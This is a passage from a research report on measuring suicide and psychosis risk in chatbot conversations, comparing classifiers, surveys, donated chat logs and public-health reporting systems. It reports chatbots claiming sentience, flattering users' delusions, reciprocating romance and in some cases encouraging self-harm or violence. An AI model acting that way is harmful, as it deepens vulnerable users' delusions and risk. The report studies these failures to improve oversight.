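Two studies make it unlikely that an error rate measured in English holds in every language, though neither was specifically about suicide. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) translated 100 emergency scenarios into 29 languages. Language models sometimes rated the same scenario anywhere from "Not Urgent" to "Critical" depending on the language, while human raters were consistent. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) gave models the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages and found that safety judgements agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time.

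A company's published rate could therefore rise just because its mix of users changed. Suppose specificity is 99.9% for users who write in English and 99.5% for users who write in other languages, and true prevalence is 0.15% in both groups. If the second group grows from 20% to 40% of users, the flagged rate rises by a quarter, from 0.31% to 0.39%.

Long conversations are hard to classify because the warning signs may be spread over many messages. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) built a safety filter that checks one exchange at a time. They warn that it can give a definite but wrong result when the risk shows only across several messages, but they did not measure how often this happens. A classifier that processes the whole conversation avoids this problem but costs more to run.

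### A test on real conversations

Few published studies have checked a suicide-risk classifier against a random sample of real chatbot conversations. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this for Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of them work. They took 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. They had a language model check each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

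To test the judge, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the software's results. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, or 1%. The judge had flagged all six on at least three of its four readings, along with five conversations in which the clinicians found neither, so its specificity was 99.2% and its precision was 54.5%.

These results are good for software that passes cases to a human reviewer but too imprecise for a public statistic. With only six true cases, the judge's real recall could be as low as 54%. Its specificity could be anywhere from 98.1% to 99.7%. Under the same three-out-of-four rule, the judge flagged 482 of all 20,000 conversations, or 2.4%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives an estimated true rate of about 1.6%, but the uncertainty in specificity alone means it could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.1%.

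The judge's precision would also drop on a general chatbot. If only 0.15% of conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 15%. A model can do well on a test set with many crisis cases and still produce far too many false flags among ordinary users. The best single model that Byun and colleagues tried matched the clinicians' full set of labels on 82% of the test posts, but more than two-thirds of all the test posts described a crisis.

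Ash has a second classifier, which shows a banner with crisis resources during the chat. Clinicians confirmed as genuine 80 conversations that the judge had flagged but this classifier had missed. Even if all 456 judge-flagged conversations that it caught were genuine, it missed 15% of the genuine ones the judge flagged. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and the classifier was not triggered when the user later wrote only in the code. The chatbot itself interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources.

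In three of the 80 confirmed conversations that depended on the chatbot alone, the user got no crisis resources from either system. All three were about self-harm without suicidal intent. Stamatis and colleagues give the failure rate as 0.38%, based on all 800 conversations that the judge had flagged, but clinicians had found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 264 of those. As a share of the 80, the failure rate is 3.8%, ten times as high, so a reporting rule would have to specify the denominator.

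### Agreement on who is in crisis

Operators test their classifiers against human labels, so a count cannot be more exact than those labels. The percentage of conversations on which labellers agree can be misleading. If two clinicians each marked 1% of conversations as suicidal purely at random, they would still agree on 98% of them, almost always because both had left the conversation unmarked. Researchers therefore use measures that correct for chance agreement, most commonly Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In one comparison in *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model and human experts agreed on 78–87% of simulated counselling dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33–0.39.

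Clinicians can agree well on labels when they have clear written rules. Byun and colleagues had two experts independently label 60 posts per round and then discuss their disagreements. Agreement on suicidal thoughts rose from a kappa of 0.64 in the first round to 0.81 in the second, after the group had refined its guidelines, but agreement on domestic violence fell from 0.76 to 0.52. Sixty posts contain only a few examples of each problem, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

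Severity is harder to agree on than the type of crisis. Lyu and colleagues had two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology label 94 messages. The trainees chose the same category for 81 messages (kappa 0.79) but the same severity for only 59 (kappa 0.51), although they were rarely more than one level apart. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated users and found that clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the level written into the user's profile 72% of the time. Most of the mismatched ratings were too low, though the simulated users may have failed to convey the intended risk. These findings are a reason for caution with any statistic limited to "high" or "imminent" risk, since many people fall close to the cutoff.

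### Agreement on what a good response is

Judging a chatbot's reply is a separate task from labelling a user's message, and the evidence on it is more mixed. That evidence includes the 71–77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages on eight five-point scales, such as empathy and potential for harm. The psychiatrists had trained together on the scales for 90 minutes. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings came from real differences between the replies, and the rest came from the raters and from measurement error. The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about most other topics, and slightly more still about hallucinations.

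The disagreement was systematic. On the scale for professional boundaries, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a score of 2, reserving high marks for chatbots that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Both positions are reasonable, but an average of their scores reflects neither. The study had only three raters, too few to show how common each view is.

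Bentley and colleagues got much better agreement by asking more specific questions. Six clinicians at Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test, used a form with 30 items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 on a scale similar to kappa. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) also reports substantial agreement between human raters who used clinician-designed criteria for replies to users with psychosis.

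Even with the detailed form, the Spring Health clinicians disagreed a quarter of the time. The most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst. For public statistics, recording whether the chatbot did a specific thing, such as give a working crisis number, would be safer than judging whether its response was "appropriate".

### Comparing companies and years

Raw flag rates from two companies should not be compared, even if both call the category "suicidal intent". A fair comparison needs the same definition, unit and period, similar treatment of fiction and of people worried about a friend, and separate figures for major languages and age groups. Each company would also have to correct its figures for error rates measured on its own recent conversations. The comparison would be most convincing if one outside team labelled random samples from both companies, because its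 habits of judgement would affect both figures alike. With simple random sampling, the team would need to review about 64,000 users per company to measure a rate of 0.15% to within 0.03 percentage points, so in practice it would need Pinterest-style sampling and a well-tested language model.

Large differences between products are easier to establish than small ones. If a companion app had a corrected rate of 2% and a general assistant had 0.15%, most of the errors described here would be too small to explain the gap, but they could explain a gap between 0.15% and 0.20%.

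Comparing one company's flag rates over time is easier, as long as its classifier, threshold and mix of users stay the same. The false flags then stay roughly constant, so a change in the flag rate probably reflects a real change, but understates its size. In the first example, if the number of people in crisis doubled from 1,500 to 3,000, the flag rate would rise by 57% with a specificity of 99.9%, and by only 21% with a specificity of 99.5%.

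A change in the software can easily affect the count more than any real trend does. In September, Stamatis and colleagues sent conversations for review if the judge had flagged them at least once in four readings. In December they required three flags, because clinicians could not keep up with the false alarms. Rates published without explaining this change would have shown a fall from 5.8% to 2.2%. With the three-flag threshold applied to both months, the rate fell from 2.6% to 2.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Lyu and colleagues found that their filter blocked 6% of replies in a test set before a revision and 16% after it. They traced most of the increase to new wording in the language model's instructions and very little to the rules themselves.

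A company can update its classifier and keep its counts comparable over time if it runs the old and new versions on the same sample of conversations and publishes both results. Similarly, when Pinterest finds that its labels have drifted, it measures the error rates again, applies the correction and revises the figures for the affected days. An operator that deletes chats quickly would have to run both versions side by side before switching, because it could not recount the deleted chats later.

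## What surveys, chat logs and clinicians show without company data

Outside researchers cannot run a classifier over ChatGPT's logs, so they have surveyed users and clinicians and persuaded a few people to share their chats. This work shows that many people take emotional problems to chatbots, and how some of those conversations went badly wrong. It does not show how often crises occur on any one service.

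### How many people say they use chatbots for support

The best-known figures for young people come from two surveys led by RAND, a US research organisation. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13.1% had sought advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous, based on a survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 19.2%, or about 8.2 million young people nationwide, based on a similar question put to 1,009 people in November 2025.

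Some of the rise may come from changes in the survey. The second version added "stressed" to the list of feelings and drew respondents from one panel instead of two. Even so, chance alone would not usually produce a six-point gap in samples of this size.

More young people had sought such advice by the second survey, but apparently no more of them were doing so at least monthly. In the first survey, 65.5% of those who had sought it did so at least monthly, or 8.6% of all respondents. In the second, the figure was 42.8%, or 8.2% of all respondents. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the press release for the second survey, led with the rise of "more than 40%" and did not mention that the share of monthly users had hardly changed.

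The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 10% use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. JCOTS gives Pew's combined result as 14%, apparently by adding the two figures. That double-counts anyone who does both, so the share who do either is between 10% and 14%.

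The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a much higher number. Its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that 33% of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Enock and Margetts's Oxford Internet Institute study, *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 31% of regular users of large language models had turned to them for personal and emotional support. The highest figure comes from a survey for George Mason University, described in Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*.

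| Survey | Sample | Date | Use asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, first survey | 1,058 Americans aged 12–21 | Feb–March 2025 | Ever sought advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues, second survey | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21 | Nov 2025 | Ever sought advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults | Feb 2026 | Emotional support or advice; companionship | 10%; 4% |
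| AISI | 2,028 UK adults | Published 2025 | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| Enock and Margetts | Regular users in the UK | Published 2026 | Personal and emotional support | 31% |
| George Mason, in Open Minds | 507 US adults | Dec 2025 | Managing stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 53.6% |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from the wording of the questions. "Social interaction" in the AISI question could include joking with a chatbot, and "managing stress" could include asking one to plan a difficult week. The surveys also use different denominators. About half of US adults do not use chatbots, so Pew's 10% of all adults is about 20% of chatbot users, which is closer to the Oxford figure for regular users.

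The surveys' results are closer when they cover similar people. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives a rate for adults under 30 close to the 24.1% among 18-to-21-year-olds in the second RAND survey.

Recruitment may explain some of the rest. AISI surveyed people who were about to take part in an experiment on relationships with AI, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). The sample matched the UK census, but people with no interest in chatbots may still have been less likely to sign up. George Mason found that 53.6% of American adults were using chatbots to manage stress in December, while Pew found that only 49% were using them for anything in February. For both to be right, practically every chatbot user in the country would have to be using one for stress. That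 is not plausible, and Pew's sample is ten times as large.

Pew's survey had a response rate of 3%, counting every stage of recruitment. Pew weights the answers to match the population by age, sex and other characteristics, but this can't fully correct the result if people in severe distress are less likely to answer surveys.

The results for teenagers diverge even more. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reported a Pew survey finding that 12% of US teens use chatbots for emotional support or advice. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites another survey, of 1,060 teens, in which 72% had used an AI "companion" at least once and 33% had done so for social interaction or relationships, a category that included practising conversation. A politician could cite any of these figures for roughly the same age group.

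People may also misjudge their own use. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* argues that people often find emotional support by accident while using a general chatbot for a task. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared survey answers with chats that participants had donated. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 47.8% of the others had at least one companion-like conversation. The answers and chats don't necessarily conflict, since companionship can be a secondary reason, but a survey that asks about purposes will miss people who weren't looking for support.

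Surveys can cover every chatbot at once, including those whose makers publish nothing, and can reach people who use none. Researchers can also ask respondents about life outside the chat. In the second RAND survey, 63% of those who had sought advice from a chatbot had told nobody about it.

Surveys like Pew's are far too small to measure crises. If OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.15% applied to the 2,605 chatbot users in Pew's sample, about four of them would have shown signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. A rise from four to eight could easily be chance, even if all eight were willing to tell the survey.

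### What donated chats contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of chatbot conversations linked to harm. The researchers obtained 391,562 messages, in 4,761 conversations, from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, that they could not parse, or that showed no sign of delusions.

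The researchers drew up 28 codes for things a message might contain, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. On a test set of 560 labels, Gemini's agreement with the majority of human readers had a kappa of 0.57, slightly below the humans' agreement with one another (0.61). Agreement was much lower for some codes, with a kappa of only 0.08 for whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

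Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and described the user or the user's ideas as having grand significance in 37.5%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within three messages. Conversations continued for about twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Affection may prolong chats, or people who intend to chat for longer may be more affectionate.

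Two of the researchers read every message that the software had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 marked as suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked as violent. The software probably missed others, because the researchers had set a high threshold to avoid false flags. After the 69 suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings 66.2% of the time, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases, or about seven.

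The results for violence are less clear. In most places, the paper says the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, but one passage gives the figure as 17%. That may be a mix-up with the 16.7% of cases in which it discouraged violence.

These percentages are not failure rates for ChatGPT or any other product, because people whose chatbot calmed them down and gave them a helpline number had little reason to send in their logs. The study also has no comparison group. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that many of the behaviours they coded also occur in ordinary conversations, so chatbots may flatter contented users as much as they flattered the people in the study.

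The logs also can't show whether OpenAI's newer models handle distress better, as the company claims. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5, and Moore and colleagues had too little data to say whether the two models differed.

The logs do show the order of events. One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and later came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Another fell in love with a chatbot, came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a commentary on chatbot safety, argues that risk tends to build up over days or weeks.

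### Accounts sent to the Human Line Project

Etienne Brisson founded the Human Line Project after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and started cutting off relatives. The project has almost 450 accounts from 31 countries, and they involve more men than women, according to Mills Rodrigo. The accounts cover all the major chatbots, but mostly ChatGPT.

Brisson acknowledges the selection bias. A case enters the collection only if someone hears of the group, blames the chatbot at least in part, and is willing to describe a humiliating or frightening episode to strangers. A person who is still deluded will probably not write in, though a relative might. The large share of ChatGPT cases may only reflect how many people use it. Researchers would need the number of such episodes per million users of each service to tell whether ChatGPT is riskier than its rivals.

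The collection is more useful for showing how these episodes begin. Brisson estimates that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis started with someone looking for therapy. In separate interviews with nine people who had been through such episodes, more than half had first used the chatbot for practical work. Both samples are unrepresentative, but both suggest that most of these episodes don't start with someone seeking therapy. If that is even roughly right, survey questions about "mental health advice" miss many of the people who get into serious trouble, and a reporting duty that covered only therapy and companion apps would miss them too.

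### What clinicians see

In January 2026 the *New York Times* published the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists whose patients used chatbots. The accounts were overwhelmingly negative, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Clinicians with a troubling case are more likely to talk to a reporter about it, so the balance of good and bad stories is weak evidence about patients in general. One forensic psychiatrist counted two such cases among about 30 people she had evaluated the year before. That is 7%, but with so few people the underlying rate could be anywhere from 1% to 22%, and forensic patients are an unusual group.

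The American Psychological Association ran a more systematic survey of 1,242 licensed psychologists in April 2026. *Psychologists Report Widespread Patient Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Particle.news, 2026) reports that 77% had patients who had discussed using chatbots for purposes such as emotional support, diagnosis or companionship. A survey earlier that year drew 97 responses, and only a third of those professionals had met patients who used AI for mental health, according to *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* (JMIR Publications, 2026).

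The 77% is a share of psychologists, and the share of patients could be far lower. If each psychologist saw 30 patients and 5% of patients mentioned a chatbot, about 79% of psychologists would have at least one such patient. Clinicians also hear only what patients choose to tell them, and most of the young people in the RAND survey had told nobody.

Clinical records avoid some of these problems, because clinicians write them at the time and not in answer to a survey about AI. Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, reviewed a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The review probably missed cases, because a note mentions a chatbot only if the subject came up and the psychiatrist thought it worth recording. A mention in the notes also doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the harm. In *Substance-induced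 manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on a single patient, the clinicians judged that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. They call for long-term population studies to find out how common such harm is.

No published study seems to have matched people's chatbot logs with their hospital records or calls to a crisis line. Without any company's cooperation, a helpline could ask callers where they got the number, but it would not learn how many people saw the number in a chat and never called.

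### Questions that need the operator's records

Several questions require either all the conversations on a service or a random sample of them, which only the operator can draw:

- What share of users show signs of suicidal intent, psychosis or heavy dependence in a given month, and is that share growing?
- When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, how often does the chatbot fail to point to help, and how often does it encourage self-harm?
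- Did either of those rates change in the weeks after a new model or safeguard went live? Surveys are too infrequent and too small to detect this, and donated logs arrive months later.
- How many of the people who show signs of a crisis one week still show them a month later?
- How often does a conversation about work or homework turn into one about suicide or a delusion, and after how many messages?
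- Do chatbots flatter users and claim to be sentient more often in conversations that show signs of delusion than in ordinary ones of the same length?

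## What disease notification shows

Health authorities were once in much the same position as outsiders are with chatbots today. Doctors knew which of their patients had smallpox or cholera, but officials often heard of an outbreak only when people began to die. Notification laws changed this by requiring doctors, and later laboratories, to report each case. Researchers have since measured compliance with these laws.

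In 1878 the US Congress authorised the Public Health Service to collect figures on cholera, smallpox, plague and yellow fever, according to *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006* (Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues, 2011). Britain's Infectious Disease (Notification) Act of 1889 required doctors and heads of households to report certain diseases to the local medical officer. It applied immediately in London, and Parliament made it compulsory throughout England and Wales ten years later. In 1951 American state epidemiologists met at the request of what is now the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They founded the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE) and drew up the first national list of notifiable conditions (CSTE, 2023).

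### From a sick child to a weekly table

Suppose a doctor in Ohio sees a child with a fever and a rash and suspects measles. State law requires the doctor to tell the health department, and the laboratory that finds the virus must report it too. The department learns the child's name, asks the family who else may have caught the disease, and checks the facts against a case definition, which is a fixed, published rule for what counts as a case. It then sends CDC a record without the child's name. CDC includes the case in its provisional weekly figures and publishes final figures once a year.

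About 3,000 health departments take part in US case surveillance, and CDC receives reports of nearly 2.7 million cases a year, covering about 120 conditions, according to CDC's *What is Case Surveillance?*. Each state decides which conditions doctors and laboratories must report, and the states then notify CDC voluntarily.

CSTE sets the case definitions so that every health department counts the same thing. Most definitions sort cases by the strength of the evidence. A *confirmed* case has usually been proven by a laboratory test. A *probable* case has typical symptoms and weaker evidence, such as contact with a known patient, and a *suspected* case has even less evidence. Under the protocol in CDC (2026), states should pass on only confirmed cases for measles, all three kinds for dengue, and every case for whooping cough, before anyone has classified it.

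The protocol also sets deadlines, which depend on how urgently officials may need to act:

| Deadline for telling CDC | Examples |
|---|---|
| By phone within 4 hours | Smallpox; anthrax from an unknown source |
| By phone within 24 hours | Measles; human rabies; naturally occurring anthrax that responds to treatment |
| In the next regular report | Lyme disease; chlamydia; lead in blood |

The list includes several conditions that are not infections, such as cancer and pesticide poisoning, but no psychiatric ones.

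According to CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System*, members of CSTE or CDC propose adding a condition in a position statement, which health departments vote on at CSTE's annual meeting. Under a rule described in CSTE (2009), the statement had to explain the purpose of notification and how the information would be shared. The board can approve an addition between meetings, but CSTE treats it as void unless members ratify it at the next one. CDC's *Data collection* explains that conditions can also be removed from the list if surveillance is not useful.

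A similar rule would suit chatbot statistics. Anyone proposing that operators count emotional reliance, for example, would have to say what a regulator or clinician would do if the figure doubled. The regulator could later drop measures that nobody used.

American health departments receive each patient's name, but in Bavaria even the local authorities do not receive the name or full date of birth of someone with Lyme disease. This protects patients, but *Epidemiological Surveillance of Lyme Borreliosis in Bavaria, Germany, 2013–2020* acknowledges that individual cases are difficult to trace as a result. Chatbot operators would face the same trade-off, because a figure that cannot be traced to the underlying conversations is safe to publish but hard to check.

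### How many cases go unreported

Doctors leave many cases unreported despite the law. Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose (2002), in *Completeness of notifiable infectious disease reporting in the United States*, reviewed 33 studies from 1970 to 1999 and found that the share of cases reported ranged from 9% to 99%. The share depended most on the disease, averaging 79% for AIDS, sexually transmitted diseases and tuberculosis, and 49% for all others. For rare and serious diseases such as rabies or plague, it may approach 100% of diagnosed cases, according to CDC's training text *Public Health Surveillance*.

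Later studies also found low reporting rates. Sickbert-Bennett and colleagues used diagnosis codes to identify patients at eight large North Carolina health systems, then looked for them in the state's disease records for 2000–2006. For 49 of 53 diseases, fewer than half of the patients were in the records. The state had about 45% of salmonella cases but only 3% of toxic shock syndrome cases. Diseases with simple definitions based on a laboratory test tended to be reported more often. A stool culture can establish salmonella, while toxic shock requires at least four symptoms and has no specific test. Most signs of a mental health crisis, like toxic shock, lack a simple definition based on a test.

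The North Carolina figures probably exaggerate under-reporting for some diseases, because wrong diagnosis codes can inflate the count of cases. Nine patients had a code for smallpox, which had already been eradicated. The state had reports for 100 of the 1,439 patients with a tuberculosis code, or 7%, but a check of medical records found that only 29% of tuberculosis codes were right. At that rate, there would be about 417 real cases, and the reported share would be nearer 24%.

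Laboratories report far more reliably than doctors. *Completeness and timeliness of notifiable disease reporting* (Dixon, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined 9,034 cases that the health department in Indianapolis knew about, covering seven diseases. Laboratories had reported 84% of them, and doctors and hospital staff 19%. Laboratory reports arrived an average of 2.2 days after the test and the others 10.5 days after, though doctors more often included details such as the patient's address. Both percentages are probably too high, because a case that nobody reported would usually be missing from the total.

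Much of the laboratories' advantage comes from software. *A Comparison of the Completeness and Timeliness of Automated Electronic Laboratory Reporting* (Overhage, Grannis and McDonald, 2008), an earlier study in the same city, tested a program that searched laboratory results for notifiable diseases. The program found more than four times as many cases as paper reports did, and found them about eight days sooner.

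The program also made mistakes that a chatbot classifier might make. It misread organism names in free text and wrongly reported four cases of Ebola. All 22 of the rubella cases it reported were women whose routine pregnancy tests had found antibodies, which can come from a vaccine or an old infection. Laboratories often write "no Shigella, salmonella, or E coli" for a negative result, so the software had to recognise the word "no". A classifier has the same difficulty with a user who writes "I'm not suicidal, but I can't sleep".

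Automation does not always produce such a large gain. In a Pittsburgh study, *Automatic Electronic Laboratory-Based Reporting of Notifiable Infectious Diseases*, the electronic system captured 74% of cases and the paper system 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. But a review of hepatitis A studies, *Underreporting of hepatitis A in non-endemic countries*, also found that reporting was most complete where laboratories reported automatically or where particular staff were responsible for reporting. Completeness ranged from 4% to 97% across the studies reviewed.

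*Enhancing the notification system for surveillance of infectious diseases in Qatar* reports a survey answered by 541 health workers. Of these, 58% cited a high workload as a barrier to reporting, 47% said they received no feedback, and 41% were reluctant to violate patients' privacy. A chatbot operator, like a large laboratory, is better placed to report than a busy doctor, because its records are already in one place and software can count them every week at little extra cost. Regulators would also have only a few dozen companies to supervise, compared with hundreds of thousands of doctors.

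### Lyme disease: a new definition

Until 2022, American health departments had to collect clinical information, such as whether the patient had the typical rash, before they could count a case of Lyme disease. Some high-incidence states could not keep up and devised their own methods, and many of their cases were never reported to CDC. The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists and CDC then changed the definition so that high-incidence states could count cases from laboratory evidence alone.

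*Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition*, by Kugeler, Earley and colleagues, found that reported Lyme disease cases in the United States rose by 68.5%, from an average of 37,118 a year in 2017–2019 to 62,551 in 2022. In Massachusetts, they rose from 144 to 5,052. The researchers attributed the national increase to the revised definition rather than to a greater risk of infection, and cautioned that the change ruled out detailed comparison with earlier years.

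The old figures had made Massachusetts look almost free of the disease, with 2.1 reported cases per 100,000 people compared with 97.6 in neighbouring Rhode Island. Similarly, a chatbot company that reports an unusually low rate of suicidal conversations may have few users in crisis, or its method may miss them.

The new count for 2022 is still only about 13% of the roughly 476,000 Lyme disease diagnoses that CDC estimates doctors make each year. It is more useful for comparing states that use the same definition than for estimating how many people fall ill.

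### Listeria: seven cases in a week

Colorado normally has about two cases of listeriosis, a dangerous food-borne infection, each August. On 2 September 2011, the state told CDC it had received reports of seven cases since 28 August. By 6 September, interviewers had established that all seven patients had eaten cantaloupe in the month before they fell ill. Investigators traced the melons to Jensen Farms, which recalled them on 14 September, according to CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Associated with Jensen Farms Cantaloupe* (2011).

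The interviews alone would not have been conclusive, because cantaloupe is popular. But CDC had asked listeriosis patients the same questions for years. Of 85 older people who had caught the disease outside any outbreak in previous Augusts, 64% had eaten cantaloupe, compared with all of the first 19 patients in this outbreak. Even with the quick response, 33 people died, according to CDC's later count in *2011 Outbreak of Listeria Infections Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms*.

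Officials could tell the count was unusual because they knew how many cases were normal in Colorado, but they found the cause by talking to the patients. Aggregate statistics from a chatbot operator could provide a similar warning. If the share of users with signs of psychosis tripled in the month after a model update, a regulator would know to look for an explanation, but somebody would have to read conversations from before and after the update to find it.

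### Self-harm in hospitals

Several places already count self-harm or suicide attempts systematically, some because the law requires it. Oregon has required hospitals to report suicide attempts by people under 18 since the late 1980s. The form may ask for the patient's date of birth, sex and race, the method, and any attempts in the past 12 months. Oregon Revised Statutes' *Report form; contents* (2019) requires the state health authority to compile the results and report them to the public. A companion provision, Oregon Revised Statutes' *2017 ORS 441.750* (2017), protects doctors and hospitals from liability if they act in good faith.

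Oregon later replaced the forms with an electronic system that collects the information from emergency departments. Oregon ACEP's *Changes to adolescent suicide reporting ORS 441.750*, a notice from the state's association of emergency physicians, told hospital staff that they no longer had to fill anything in. Oklahoma can require hospitals to report suicide attempts by people of any age, but limits the use of identifying details to statistics and data analysis, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Mandatory Reporting of Attempted Suicides*.

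Ireland's national self-harm registry sends its own trained staff to review the records of every emergency department in the country, using one definition, rather than depending on hospitals to report. Between 2003 and 2009 they recorded 75,119 visits by 48,206 people, according to Perry, Corcoran and colleagues (2012), in *The Incidence and Repetition of Hospital-Treated Deliberate Self Harm*. Counting both visits and people shows how many visits were repeats. *The impact of guidance on the supply of codeine-containing products* reports that the staff work independently of the hospitals and have yearly quality checks. Keeping the same method for years also lets researchers study questions that a registry's founders had not thought of. That paper, for example, used the registry to examine overdoses before and after new guidance for pharmacists on selling codeine.

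English data show how much the counting method affects the recorded rate of self-harm. *Rates of self-harm presenting to general hospitals* (Clements, Turnbull and colleagues, 2016) compared routine hospital statistics with a dedicated study in Oxford, Manchester and Derby. The study's staff searched emergency records for words such as "lacerations" and "collapse", then read each record for evidence of self-harm. The rate for England in the routine statistics was about 60% below the study's rate.

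Part of that gap may be real, since self-harm could be more common in the three cities than in the country as a whole. But when Clements and colleagues compared the same places, the routine emergency figures were 45% lower than the dedicated study's in Manchester and 34% lower in Oxford, but 15% higher in Derby. Between 2003 and 2012 the routine data showed a general rise, while the dedicated study found a fall and then a rise. A poor count therefore can't be relied on to show even the direction of a trend, because the share of cases it misses can change from year to year.

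All these systems begin when someone reaches a hospital. The White Mountain Apache Tribe in Arizona also counts suicidal thoughts, so its system is closer to a chatbot operator's. In 2001 the tribal council required first responders to report suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths, and in 2006 it extended the duty to everyone in the community, according to *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing a Community Suicide Database and Prevention Program*. After a report, a case manager looks for the person and interviews them face to face to check the report and offer help. *Planning for implementation and sustainability of a community-based suicide surveillance system* explains that the team confirms an event only after reviewing this information.

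Suicide deaths were 38% lower and attempts 53% lower in the six years after the full programme began than in the six years before, according to *Strategic Directions in Preventive Intervention Research to Advance Health Equity*. The tribe has about 14,000 enrolled members, so the change in deaths involves small numbers, and other things may have changed over the same period. The programme also included school lessons, public education and work with elders, so it is weak evidence that reporting alone reduces suicide. It is better evidence that a community can count suicidal thoughts if somebody follows up each report.

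### Drugs and medical devices

Safety reports on medicines cover harm that a product may have caused. In the United States, a drug maker that learns of a serious side effect not listed on the label must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days, the same deadline Virginia's Senate bill set for chatbot incidents. Device makers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. Doctors and patients can also report drug side effects, mostly voluntarily.

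The FDA publishes much of this information, but warns that people can't use it to calculate how common a side effect is. Suppose it receives 200 reports of liver damage from drug A and 50 from drug B. If ten million people take A and one million take B, the reported rate is 20 per million for A and 50 per million for B, so B looks worse. But if doctors reported half of B's cases and only a twentieth of A's, the true rates would be 400 per million for A and 100 per million for B. The reports do not include the number of people taking each drug or the share of cases that went unreported. A news story about a drug can also lead to many more reports even if the drug's safety hasn't changed.

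Analysts partly get around this by comparing reports with one another. If liver damage accounts for 10% of all reports about drug A but only 2% of reports about other drugs, the ratio is 5, which may justify a closer look. A regulator that received incident reports from several chatbot operators could do the same with delusions or suicide attempts. This method picks out a product that differs from the rest, so it would miss a fault that all chatbots shared.

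A chatbot operator can count its active users and, less exactly, those who show signs of a crisis, whereas a drug maker does not see who takes its pills or how they feel afterwards. A law that required only incident reports would match the rules for medicines, but would leave these counts, the operator's most useful information, unpublished.

### How far the analogy goes

Chatbot reporting would share some features with each system:

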